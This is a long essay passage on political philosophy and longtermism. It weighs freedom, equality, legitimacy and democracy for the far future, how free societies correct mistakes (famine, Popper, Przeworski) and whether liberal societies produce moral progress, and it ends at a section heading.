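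To compare outcomes, Schmidt adds up everyone's freedom but gives more weight to gains for people who have little. If person 1 has freedom f₁, person 2 has f₂ and so on, the total is w(f₁) + w(f₂) + …, where w rises with f but more and more slowly. If w were the square root, raising someone from 1 unit to 4 would add 1 to the total, while raising someone from 100 to 103 would add about 0.15. Because there may be so many future people, even small effects on each could dominate the total.

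The formula also implies that it is good to create more people who will be free, which gives Schmidt a reason to prevent human extinction. He admits that this reason is much weaker for anyone who thinks freedom is mainly something to respect, because people who never exist cannot have their freedom violated. He suspects that future people could be much freer than we are, but the formula's weights may still favour poor people today over descendants who will have plenty of options anyway.

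Schmidt argues from uncertainty that longtermists should be liberals. People who want to help the far future don't know what will happen or which moral theory is right, and having options is useful on many forecasts and theories. He accepts that a fundamentalist theocracy has a small chance of being the best political system. But on many other credible views it would be far worse than liberal democracy, so it is the riskier choice. Freedom also lets later generations, who will probably know more, reverse decisions that turn out badly.

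Schmidt himself raises the most serious objection. If trillions of future people count, their freedom might outweigh ours, and liberals would have to support severe restrictions now for the sake of a free future. He replies that present and future freedom rarely conflict. Institutions tend to persist, so the best way to have a free society later is usually to have one now, and promises of a short dictatorship followed by freedom have not turned out well. Catastrophes such as pandemics also take away freedom in the near term, so preventing them helps people alive today.

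This generalisation is plausible, but it is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Bostrom has asked what would happen if anyone could build something as destructive as a nuclear weapon in a garage. Preventing disaster might then require constant surveillance of everyone, which Schmidt's formula doesn't rule out. He says that longtermists could add limits on what they may do to present people, and a liberal who thinks freedom is something to respect would want strong limits.

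### Equality

People have equal political standing if they all have the same basic rights and an equal say in government. Equal consideration of interests means giving the same weight to similar interests, no matter whose they are. A baby can receive equal consideration without having a vote, and a government can give little weight to the interests of a permanent minority even when everyone in that minority can vote.

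Some egalitarians value equal standing in itself and object to subordination even when the subordinates are comfortable. Others think it is bad in itself for some people to have less than others. This second view can lead to strange conclusions over long periods. An empty world contains no inequality, so anyone who cared only about avoiding inequality would have a reason to welcome human extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit also asked whether it matters that thirteenth-century Inca peasants were worse off than people today. Schmidt and Barrett think that any plausible egalitarian view would let large gains in welfare outweigh concerns about inequality.

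Equal standing is also useful because it changes what rulers have to do to stay in power. Goldstein and Salib take this argument from selectorate theory, a model in which leaders spend public money on whoever keeps them in office. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. If he needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each $100,000, but if he needs 5 million voters, he can give each only $20. He would then do better to spend the money on clean water, if each voter values it at more than $20. The incentive should work as well in the far future, as long as power depends on a large share of the population. People who have no say benefit only if they happen to want the same things as people who do.

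How much economic equality matters for the long run is more disputed. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks longtermists can mostly ignore equality because growth compounds. An extra percentage point of growth each year would make a society about seven times as rich after 200 years as it would otherwise be. Schmidt and Daan Juijn reply that more equal societies probably have lower emissions and are harder for a rich elite to capture, and that both effects would also matter increasingly over time.

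One person, one vote might not survive if people could create voters. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI agents may be cheap to copy and easy to shape. If every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest limiting how fast AI agents may reproduce, or denying the vote to those that only carry out their owners' wishes. Equal consideration has a related problem, because a billion copies that really had interests would have a very strong claim on everyone else's resources.

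Neither kind of equality settles who belongs among the equals, which is what the moral circle objection is about.

### Justice, legitimacy and democracy

Schmidt and Barrett test the political values of justice, equality, freedom, legitimacy and democracy against longtermism. What they call the stakes-sensitivity argument challenges all five. Most people accept that saving many lives in an emergency can override ordinary rights and procedures. Decisions about the far future may affect trillions of lives, so according to the argument, their consequences should largely determine what we choose, whatever justice or democracy would otherwise require.

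They find that freedom and equality conflict with longtermism less than one might expect, because longtermists can try to make future people free and equal. Justice is harder to reconcile with longtermism, because people usually owe it to someone in particular, and if humanity died out, there would be no future people to whom anyone had been unjust. A longtermist could treat justice as something to promote instead, but it isn't obvious what to count. Trying to minimise injustice makes extinction look attractive, while trying to maximise justice implies that a large country is more just than a small one simply because more people live there.

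Schmidt and Barrett find legitimacy, a government's right to rule, the hardest value to reconcile with longtermism. It is usually thought to depend on the consent of the governed, on a fair democratic procedure or, as Rawls held, on laws that all reasonable citizens could accept. Most citizens have not agreed to longtermist priorities. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that a threat as serious as climate change could make emergency powers legitimate. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that a state can earn the right to rule just by doing enough good. They also warn that longtermists should fear a permanent state of emergency, because it could lead to a totalitarian regime or lock in bad values.

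One problem with democracy is that politicians worry mostly about the next election. Some theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it, which seems to include future generations. Others would include only the people a government rules, and Ludvig Beckman argues that no government rules future people, since they can repeal its laws. His argument would be much weaker if the present generation locked in its values.

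Institutions that defended the future against present voters would need a lot of power. Gregory and Maheshwari think such institutions would have to replace the core structures of democracy. But Roman Krznaric found a strong positive correlation between democracy and how well governments pursue long-run goals. Schmidt and Barrett know of no other systematic attempt to measure how well governments do this. The correlation is encouraging, but wealth may explain part of it, since rich countries are more likely to be democratic and can better afford to invest in the future.

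They think longtermism is more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy than to weaken it. But if the stakes-sensitivity argument is sound, good evidence that another system served the far future better would be a reason to abandon democracy. Someone who values equal standing for its own sake would want to resist that argument.

### Seven features of liberal democracy

It may be better to judge the features of liberal democracy separately than to ask whether the whole is good for the far future. In *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions* (2021), Barnes and Buhl split liberal democracy into seven features and guess, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much of each a longtermist should want.

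| Feature | Meaning | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive democracy | Elections are free and fair, and the losers leave office peacefully | 7 |
| Accuracy | Election results reflect voters' preferences | 8 |
| Responsiveness | Policies reflect voters' preferences | 6 |
| Participation | People vote and take part in politics in other ways | 8 |
| Voter competence | Voters are well informed and make good decisions | 10 |
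| Liberalism | The rule of law and individual rights limit the government | 8 |
| Inclusion | Most or all people have rights, and decisions take account of most or all beings | 9 |

Barnes and Buhl think most of these features make authoritarian rule and wars between great powers less likely, but that their other effects vary. Free speech allows people to argue for beings whom society neglects, but also makes it easier to spread information about dangerous technologies. Responsiveness helps or harms animals depending on whether voters care about them more or less than politicians do. Barnes and Buhl did this work in about three weeks as interns and expected to have got some things wrong, so the scores are best read as guesses.

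The distinctions are more useful than the scores. Barnes and Buhl imagine a society in which property-owning white men enjoy full liberal rights alongside a slave economy. Their definition would give it the highest score for liberalism, and it would score badly only on inclusion, but they wouldn't call it a liberal democracy. Inclusion combines rights with consideration of interests, and a country could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by giving every adult the vote while ignoring the suffering of animals.

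### A contented society without political freedom

Imagine a rich country whose people are healthy, safe and satisfied. They can choose their work, their religion and their friends, but they cannot vote, form parties or remove their rulers. The rulers run honest polls and mostly do what people want.

This society could be quite plural. It could also do well on Schmidt's measure of freedom, because wealth gives people many options, although its lack of political options counts against it. Schmidt notes that nearly all very rich and developed countries are in some sense liberal, except for tax havens, countries with enormous natural resources and Singapore. So prosperity without much political freedom is possible but seems rare.

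A republican would say that everyone in the country is unfree, since the rulers could take all of this away. The philosopher David Enoch considers a similar case, summarised in Hebrew University's *Liberalism and Democratic Theory*, in which a benevolent dictator uses polls to follow his subjects' deepest commitments as faithfully as the best democracy would. The subjects might feel at home under his laws, but they would not be sovereign, and Enoch thinks that this may be enough to make the regime unjustifiable.

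This will not persuade someone who cares only about how satisfied people are, but even they should worry about the long run. Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which rulers share wealth because they fear a revolution. People have no reason to trust that the sharing will continue once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is hard to take back. In the contented society, people depend entirely on the goodwill of their present rulers and of every later ruler. If each new ruler had a 90% chance of being as good as the last, the chance of ten good successions in a row would be about 35%.

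So over a few decades, the objection to this society depends mostly on whether political freedom and equal standing matter in themselves, but over centuries, losing their practical benefits may be reason enough to object.

### A free federation with a cruel member

Goldstein and Salib imagine a far future in which many planets govern themselves within a loose federation. Wider levels of government would demand less, and the widest might require little more than peaceful relations. If 10¹⁴ people were spread evenly among the member communities and one community in a thousand practised cruelty, 100 billion people would live in cruel communities, more than ten times the number of people alive today.

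Whether the others should interfere depends partly on who the victims are. If they are adults who have chosen a harsh religious life and can leave, there is a good case for not interfering. Kukathas would tolerate a great deal as long as people are free to leave. But a right to leave is useless to a child who knows nothing else, or to a slave who cannot escape. Schmidt's formula gives most weight to those with the least freedom, so it would strongly favour helping the child and the slave. Even libertarians, who want very little government, usually allow force to stop one person from violating another's rights.

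Equality supports both sides. The communities may claim equal standing with one another, which suggests that none should impose its values on the others. But the victims can also claim equal consideration with everybody else, and this seems more important because a community is valuable mainly for what it does for the people who live in it. People can respect plurality and still recognize that the victims have not agreed to their treatment.

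The best argument against interference is the practical one that a federation strong enough to stop cruelty everywhere could also impose its own mistakes everywhere. Caplan's worry about world government would apply to it. A more cautious federation could guarantee a few basic rights, help people to leave and forbid trade in the products of cruelty. These measures would do less for victims who could not leave or whose suffering produced nothing for sale, but they would give the centre less power to abuse.

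All this assumes that the other members recognise the cruelty. If the victims were animals or digital minds, and the other members treated such beings the same way, there might be no majority for protecting them. Schmidt mentions that the moral risk of allowing factory farming may far outweigh the possible benefits, even for someone who otherwise prefers to leave people free. A federation could act on this concern only if enough members were willing to restrict themselves.

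## How free societies find and undo their mistakes

The hope that free societies will shape a better future depends largely on their ability to correct mistakes. They do not do this automatically. Before a society can undo a wrong, several things usually have to happen in order:

1. A law or practice harms someone.
2. Other people find out. A free press and free speech make this more likely.
3. People argue about whether the harm is wrong and what to do about it, which is easier if they may form parties, unions and campaign groups.
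4. The people who can change the rule have a reason to change it. Elections give politicians a reason, and courts can sometimes overrule politicians who have none.
5. If the new rule turns out badly, people can change it again.

The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson (2013), in *Defending The Priority of Democracy*, give a good example from the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, when ACT UP and other activist groups confronted the US health agencies. The activists were frightened and angry, but they questioned whether the experts' usual procedures made sense during an epidemic rather than trying to take over the research. They persuaded officials and scientists to change how the agencies tested and approved antiviral drugs.

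Under a totalitarian regime this process tends to stop early because people who know about a harm are afraid to mention it. In a free society it is more likely to stop later, when everybody knows about a harm but nobody with power wants to end it.

### Removing bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theorists since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, and should have asked how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for Der Spiegel, he classified all states by whether their people can get rid of the government without bloodshed. A government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, but loses it if it knows it is safe.

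A free society can correct its mistakes even if its voters aren't wise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper denied the majority is always right and gave the public only the job of removing bad leaders. He compared good policy to science, in which people propose a theory, look for errors and try again. Reformers should change one institution at a time so they can tell which change had which effect. Someone who remakes a whole society at once can't separate the causes, and if he also silences his critics, he won't hear about the failures.

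Popper preferred two large parties to the many parties that proportional representation tends to produce. In a coalition, voters may not know whom to blame, and a party that loses its majority can often stay in office by finding a small partner. In a two-party system, a heavy defeat usually forces the losing party to change. The encyclopedia article objects that power in the United States is often divided between the parties, so voters there also have trouble assigning blame. Small parties may also help a society correct itself by raising a wrong that both large parties ignore.

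All this assumes that a government which loses an election will leave office. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski asks why it would, and why the losers of an election don't take up arms. He imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. A coin toss gives rulers no reason to behave well, but both sides may still accept the result because whoever loses today has a chance of winning later.

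Here is an example with invented numbers. In each term, the party in office gets 70% of the benefits and the other party gets 30%. The coin is fair, and each party values each term 90% as much as the one before. If the total benefits in one term are worth 1, having all of them forever is worth 10, and the prospects of a party that has just lost are worth 4.8. Suppose a rebellion has an even chance of winning everything for good but destroys a fifth of it. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the losers do better to wait. But if the party in office had a 99% chance of winning each toss, the losers' prospects would fall to about 3.3, and they would do better to fight.

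Przeworski thinks a permanent agreement between the two sides on how to divide everything would fail, because nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. Whoever decided the remaining questions could use that power to weaken the other side and then break the agreement. So the two sides take turns deciding them. Advanced AI might weaken this reason for taking turns. *AGI and Lock-in* describes stored minds that could apply an old agreement to situations its makers never imagined.

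A real election chooses a government, as a coin toss could, but it also shows everyone how many people would resist that government and over what, which dictators need secret police to learn.

The arrangement doesn't hold everywhere. Przeworski reports that a democracy with an income per person below $1,000 could expect to last about eight years, while no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the legislature's seats. This fits the coin-toss model, since the other parties then have little hope of winning.

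Przeworski says in a more recent interview, Selcuk Gultasli's *Professor Przeworski*, that military coups against democracies have almost disappeared since 2000. The danger now comes from elected leaders who keep holding elections but take control of the media and the courts. If their opponents protest early, they seem to be rejecting the result of a fair election, but if they wait, the government may be too strong to remove. Przeworski cites evidence that only about 6% of Americans would never accept a violation of democratic norms in exchange for something else they wanted. But he points out that such governments have lost elections in Poland and Hungary, and he thinks voters usually react once a government goes too far.

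### Revising the institutions themselves

Sometimes the institutions are at fault, not the people who run them. The American philosopher John Dewey described this problem in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He used "public" to mean a group of people so seriously affected by other people's dealings that they share an interest in controlling those dealings. When conditions change, a new public forms, but the officials of an older one still hold power and want to keep it. In a passage quoted in *The Public in Dewey's The Public and Its Problems* (2020), a post on the blog Emptywheel, Dewey says this is why states so often change their form only through revolution. He thought nobody had yet designed political and legal machinery flexible enough.

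Elizabeth Anderson, in *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), compares Dewey's account of democracy with two mathematical ones, including Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. Anderson thinks Dewey's account is better because it includes discussion as well as voting, and because it treats elections and protests as feedback on past decisions. Self-correction depends mostly on this discussion and feedback, which a theory that covers only the moment of voting leaves out.

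Knight and Johnson develop Dewey's idea. They accept that markets, courts and expert agencies may each do some jobs better than voting, but they argue that democracy is the best way to decide which institution does which job and to notice when one stops doing its job well. As Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of their book, people can almost never know in advance which institution will suit a problem, so they have to experiment and need a way to end the experiments that fail.

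Knight and Johnson don't expect debate to end in agreement. People who lose a vote are important to this argument because they have a reason to watch how the winners' policy turns out and to reopen the question if it goes badly. A ruler who got everyone to agree would have nobody to do this.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2013), in *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy*, worries that a democratic public might vote to abolish democracy. Knight and Johnson accept that this could happen but reply that the vote would hardly be unanimous, so some people would have the right and the motive to press for another decision. This reply works well for the period just after the vote, but it is much less convincing once the new rulers have closed the newspapers, when the losers still have the motive but no safe way to act on it.

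*Pragmatist theory of democracy* (2012), a blog post about Knight and Johnson's book, raises another objection. Because Knight and Johnson defend democracy by its consequences, they would apparently have to prefer an all-powerful but benevolent bureaucracy if it turned out to do slightly better, and most people would not. Knight and Johnson could answer that a bureaucracy that does better today may not do so in fifty years, and that nobody outside it would be able to say that it had stopped doing better. That answer depends on how well democracies notice and repair their own failures.

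### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen offers the best-known evidence that free societies can find and undo their mistakes when lives are at stake. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press.

Sen's explanation closely follows the steps above. Famine kills the poorest people, and newspapers report it. Opposition parties then blame the government, which has to face an election. A government can remedy famine without much difficulty by creating jobs that pay people enough to buy food. Sen notes that India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, were poor but got through severe droughts without famine.

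Sen's main contrast is China under Mao. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to rapidly industrialise the country and collectivise its farms, led to a famine in 1958–61 that killed nearly 30 million people by Sen's figure. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years. Newspapers could not criticise them, and no rival party could attack them in parliament or at an election. China was in many ways doing better economically than India at the time, so poverty alone does not explain the difference. Even Mao seems to have seen part of the problem afterwards, when he said that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

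That remark appears in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) by Thomas Myhrvold-Hanssen, who accepts most of Sen's argument but thinks the claim is too strong. His main counterexample is the Indian state of Bihar, which suffered a severe drought in 1966–67. One survey found that people's average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. The death rate rose from a normal rate of about 10 per thousand to 13.9 in 1967, and the authorities declared a famine that April. India had a free press and competitive elections throughout.

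Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends partly on what counts as a "substantial" famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen complains that Sen never properly defines famine, which makes it too easy to exclude awkward cases. Estimates of the deaths in China range from about 16.5 million to 30 million. In a population of roughly 650 million, that is 8 to 15 extra deaths per thousand people in each of three years. Bihar had about 4 per thousand in one year. China's famine was therefore deadlier and longer even on the lower estimate, and the comparison understates the difference, because it sets one badly hit Indian state against the whole of China, including provinces that suffered much less.

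Sudan is a more damaging case. It had competitive elections and a free press in 1986–89, when an exceptionally severe famine struck the south. Southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly, and the press largely ignored them. The country had the institutions on Sen's list, but they did not help the people who were starving. Newspapers in Nigeria, by contrast, helped get relief to the drought-stricken north in 1973–74, although the country was not much of a democracy. Perhaps a press that reports on the victims matters more than elections do, at least in some famines.

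Myhrvold-Hanssen also points to chronic hunger. When he wrote, more than half of India's children under five were malnourished. Journalists paid less attention to this because it changed little from year to year, and ending it would have taken far more than a relief programme. Sen describes famine as the easiest case for his argument. Democracies seem to be good at correcting sudden, visible mistakes that benefit few voters. Their record on famine is weaker evidence that they can correct harms people have got used to.

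### Why correction may matter more in the far future

Goldstein and Salib consider which of the usual arguments for markets and democracy would still apply in a world of advanced AI and space colonies. They think such a world would still need markets to discover what people want. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people cannot put it into words and reveal it only when they choose between products at different prices. A powerful AI planner could process any amount of data, but it would first have to get this information from people. Markets also correct mistakes, since firms that fail to innovate lose business to those that do.

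They are less confident that voting will remain a good way to pool information, because asking millions of voters may add little once technology makes very accurate forecasts possible. But this doesn't affect the argument from error correction, which they expect to grow stronger as the range of possible futures widens and bad policies can last longer, for example under a dictator who does not age.

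Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new policy is equally likely to be worth either +10 in every term it is in force or −10 in every term. If nobody can repeal it, its expected value over ten terms is zero. If voters can repeal a bad policy after one term and return to a value of zero, the expected value rises to 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. If the policy is worth +20 or −20 instead, the power to repeal it is worth 90. If the original policy would otherwise last a hundred terms, that power is worth 495. The power to repeal is therefore more valuable when the possible outcomes are further apart and when mistakes would otherwise last longer.

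The model assumes that voters keep this power. In a podcast about their paper, Goldstein and Salib discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might no longer need many human supporters. AI makes self-correction more valuable, but it could therefore also help a ruler abolish it.

Goldstein and Salib are cautious about extending the argument from policies to moral beliefs, but they see some reason for hope. MacAskill worries that people will avoid learning moral truths that conflict with what they want. Goldstein and Salib reply that avoiding other people makes it harder to win followers. A visionary who retreats to the desert keeps his beliefs pure but may die there without any. A preacher who wants to win people over has to talk to them, and may change his mind as a result. Goldstein and Salib admit that this favours moral progress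 only if open discussion tends towards the truth, and not just towards whatever spreads most easily.

Sen is more optimistic, because he thinks public discussion helps people form their values as well as express them. In the Indian state of Kerala, the fertility rate fell to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9, without coercion. Sen believes people there came to see a small family as a happy one largely through debate, helped by high literacy among women. They changed what they wanted, though they also stood to gain from the change themselves.

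Goldstein and Salib's defence of liberalism depends little on moral progress, because they expect markets and elections to promote welfare even among selfish people. This makes their defence stronger, since it would hold even if free societies never improved morally. But it covers only those who can buy or vote, or whom buyers and voters happen to care about. The welfare of everyone else depends heavily on whether people's values improve.

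### How long a mistake survives

If a society has a chance p each year of correcting a mistaken moral belief, the chance that the belief survives for T years is (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. On average, the society corrects it after 1/p years.

| Yearly chance of correction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 200 years | Average time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 100 years |
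| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 1,000 years |

If values can keep changing forever, both societies will eventually correct the mistake, though the slower one will do much more harm first. If values become fixed after a hundred years, the slower society has a 90% chance of keeping its mistake permanently, and the faster one has a 37% chance. The digital error correction that would preserve an institution's goals would not fix the mistake, because it repairs accidental changes to the record and would preserve cruel values as faithfully as kind ones.

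Even the faster society should not rush to settle its values. Suppose it holds twenty mistaken beliefs and corrects each independently of the others. After a hundred years it can expect to have about seven left, and the chance that it has corrected all twenty is about 1 in 9,000. Waiting another century would cut the expected number to fewer than three. The slower society would gain less from waiting, since it would still have about sixteen after the same two centuries.

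The chance of correcting a mistake in a given year depends on every step in the process. For example, if a harm has a 20% chance of becoming widely known that year, a 50% chance of then being seriously debated, and a 10% chance of then giving those in power enough reason to act, the chance of correction is the product of the three, or 1%. If the last chance falls to 1%, the product falls to 0.1%, even though the harm is just as likely to become known and debated. If any of the chances is zero every year, the mistake is never corrected.

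Nobody knows the true value of p for any moral mistake, and it is unlikely to stay constant. A campaign may get nowhere for generations and then succeed quickly, as the campaign against slavery did in some countries. Societies can also relapse. If a society has a 1% chance each year of correcting a mistake, and a 0.1% chance each year of making it again once corrected, it will spend about 9% of its time in error over the long run. If the yearly chance of relapse is 0.5%, that share rises to a third. So the freedom to reverse bad reforms also puts good ones at risk.

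### Where the process fails

The process can fail when victims are ignored or cannot speak. Southern Sudanese could describe what was happening to them, but hardly anyone in power listened. Young children and people with severe mental disabilities often cannot describe the harm done to them and depend on others to notice it. Their advocates may represent them well, but know less about the harm than the victims do and can give up without suffering for it.

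A free society can also fail to undo a harmful law because most voters gain from it. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, a law costs 10 of them $1,000 each and gives the other 90 a benefit of $50 each. The losses come to $10,000 and the gains to only $4,500, but a selfish majority will keep the law. This can happen even when everyone knows exactly what the law does and the country easily passes Popper's test, because the majority could vote the government out but doesn't want to.

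Przeworski's model explains why this can last. Parties treat each other with some restraint because each expects to lose power one day and could cause trouble if the other went too far. A permanent minority has no prospect of winning, and if it is also too weak to rebel, the majority has little selfish reason to offer it anything. Courts can protect such a minority only if the law already gives its members rights and someone can bring a case.

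These two failures make each other worse. Victims who can speak may at least shame some of the people who benefit from their suffering, and a few determined outsiders may be enough to get a law changed when nobody benefits from that suffering. Farm animals have neither advantage, since they cannot complain and most voters eat meat.

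## What moral progress is and whether liberal societies produce it

When a government drops a policy that caused a famine, almost everyone agrees that it has corrected a mistake. Changes in moral belief are harder to judge. Many societies used to condemn interracial marriage and lending money at interest, and most people in those societies now see nothing wrong with either. These changes are moral progress only if the newer attitudes are better, and someone who held the older ones would deny that they are.

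### Progress in belief and in practice

Philosophers disagree about which changes count as moral progress. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) survey the debate in *Moral progress* and distinguish a broad conception, on which any morally desirable change is progress, from narrower ones. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell hold a narrow view, on which an improvement counts only if it comes at least partly from people using their moral powers, for example by reasoning about what is right. On this view, a tyrant's death from cancer is not moral progress, even though it may leave his country much better off. Murder has declined sharply in Europe since about 1450, but Buchanan and Powell think this happened mostly because states got better at keeping the peace, not because people became less willing to kill.

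The narrow kind of moral progress matters more for the liberal argument, because if a free society improved by luck, we would have little reason to expect it to keep improving.

Moral beliefs and moral practice can each improve without the other. The podcast *Abolitionist Ideas*, with the historian John Coffey, describes Britain around 1700 as a place where people called slavery a moral evil but hardly anyone thought it could be abolished. In the nineteenth century, many countries gave up slave trading because Britain pressured them, whether or not their own people had changed their minds about it.

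Some moral progress consists of condemning more things or including more people, but Sauer and colleagues also mention dropping prohibitions that never had a good basis, such as those on homosexuality, and inventing concepts. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, women who suffered it found it much harder to explain to others what was wrong. Calling a change progress does not imply that the work is finished. As a post on the Blog of the APA (2021) points out, someone can think that women's position has improved and still criticise the inequality that remains.

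### Accounts with and without moral truth

Moral realists believe there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that these truths help explain history. Slavery, torture, colonialism and capital punishment have all declined, mostly in the last few centuries, and he thinks only a realist can explain why the changes are so recent and why they point in the same direction. In his account, intelligence tends to make people both less biased and more prestigious, so the least biased people have more influence and their views spread.

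Huemer's critics think they can explain the same trend without appealing to moral truth. The prospect of safety and protection attracts people to liberal norms whether or not the norms are true, and societies that adopt them tend to cooperate better and grow richer.

Philip Kitcher's account of progress does not need moral truth either. He thinks morality exists to overcome failures of altruism, which are roughly cases where people who live together ignore one another's needs, and that moral norms improve when they do this better. This account works well when a village finds a way to end a blood feud. Its implications are less clear when people disagree about whose needs count, because a slaveholding society might be very good at keeping the peace among its free members. Someone who calls slavery an unsolved problem must already have decided that the norms should meet the slaves' needs too.

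Buchanan and Powell focus mainly on inclusion, the extension of moral standing to people and animals who lacked it. Some writers think this is very difficult for humans because they evolved in small, competing groups. Buchanan and Powell reply that such a theory cannot explain the abolition of slavery or the human rights and animal rights movements. They think human psychology is flexible enough to become more inclusive in favourable conditions, including those in some modern societies. If liberal institutions help create those conditions, this supports the liberal argument.

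Buchanan and Powell start from changes they expect most readers to regard as progress, then ask how these came about. This is a sensible way to study causes, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts the examples, and critics complain that it takes the values of modern Western societies for granted.

MacAskill thinks people can worry about the future's values without settling whether moral realism is true. He suggests in *Better Futures* (2025) that when a realist refers to the correct moral view, an antirealist can usually substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. A society can still make moral mistakes under this reading, but two people whose ideal reflection would lead them to different preferences may disagree about which changes were corrections, with no further fact to settle the disagreement.

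### Whether the past looks like progress only because it led to us

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the charge of circularity in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The processes that led to modern Western values also produced our own values, so it is hardly surprising that we prefer modern values to older ones. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be far more authoritarian, and historians might now describe the slow defeat of liberalism as progress.

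They also offer several explanations for the spread of liberal values that don't depend on those values being right. The spread may have been a single large shift that could easily have gone another way. Liberal societies may do better in industrial economies, or countries may benefit in global trade from having the same values as their partners. If any of these is the whole explanation, the trend may not continue once AI has transformed the economy and human labour has lost its value.

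People may also overlook ways in which the world has got worse by their own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. By this standard, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. Two other possible examples are prisons, which hold far more people than they used to, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900.

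In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Elizabeth Anderson (2023) gives a good answer to the charge of circularity. She proposes judging a change in norms by the process that produced it instead of by the result. If people changed their norms because they reduced their biases, or because they tried new ways of living and learned from them, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. Medical researchers similarly trust a blinded trial more than an unblinded one, even though they don't know in advance which treatment works.

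This test can count against modern values as well as for them. Germany and Japan adopted democracy after losing a war, so their initial adoption of it is poor evidence that democracy is right, even if what they have learned since is better evidence. Some circularity remains, because somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. But people who disagree about almost everything else can often agree that nobody should judge their own case, which may be enough to make the test useful.

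### Williams on wrongs that nobody recognises

The liberal case for self-correction assumes that some of today's values are mistaken. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that at least one of the mistakes is probably very serious. By a moral catastrophe he means wrongdoing that is grave, that happens on a large scale, and for which many members of a society share responsibility. A single wrongful execution would not qualify. One of his arguments is inductive:

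1. People can do terrible things while sincerely believing that they are acting well.
2. Almost every other society has committed a moral catastrophe without recognising it.
3. We are in much the same position to judge our own values as those societies were to judge theirs.
4. So our society is probably committing one too.

Williams defends premise 1 with the example of a sincere Nazi, who might deserve less punishment than a cynical one but whose life was still a moral disaster. He assumes moral realism and accepts that a relativist would reject the premise.

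To support premise 2, he challenges the reader to name one other society that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, start unnecessary wars and routinely torture prisoners. He admits he is not a historian. The argument holds up well against the objection that this premise begs the question by judging the past by modern standards, because if the older societies were right about slavery and conquest, then we are badly wrong.

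A liberal would object to premise 3. Free societies have critics, newspapers and elections that ancient Rome lacked, so perhaps they are better placed to notice their errors. Williams replies that the Romans also thought they were special, because they had abolished human sacrifice and their neighbours had not. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He expects the first generation to get everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents did not. This makes it likely that some errors remain, but it is weaker evidence that one of them is as bad as slavery, because a society could correct its worst mistakes first.

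His other argument, which does not depend on history, is that a society could get everything its most thoughtful activists wanted and still be wrong. It could be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms children, how to punish criminals, or what it owes to the global poor and to future generations. In many areas it could err in either direction, for example by fighting too many foreign wars or too few to rescue people from tyrants. It might also be wrong about something almost nobody has considered. Williams mentions the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness that spends its life taking orders.

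If we are 95% confident that we are not catastrophically wrong about each of 15 independent issues, we should be only 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46%, confident that we have avoided catastrophic error on all of them. That leaves a 54% chance of at least one such error. Williams regards this as conservative, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. But some errors probably go together. Someone who is wrong about whether consciousness matters may be wrong about fetuses, pigs and digital minds at once. If all 15 beliefs were true or false together, the chance would be 5%. So the conclusion depends on how many separate ways there are to go wrong, but 15 does not seem like a large number.

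Williams thinks a society in this position should try to learn faster and stay flexible. It should save money for moral emergencies as it does for military ones, and write laws that lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. He criticises the amendment that brought in Prohibition because it put the ban on alcohol in the constitution, so even if a majority in Congress later saw that the ban had failed, they could not end it by ordinary legislation.

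Most of this favours free societies, and he says that a despotic government whose only aim is to stay in power could not respond to moral discoveries. But he would also consider giving up some privacy so that researchers could collect more data, and concentrating education on the most talented children. He concedes that these measures might later need to be reversed. His argument is therefore a reason to support free institutions, but also a reason to restrict some freedoms if that would speed up moral learning.

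### How slavery ended

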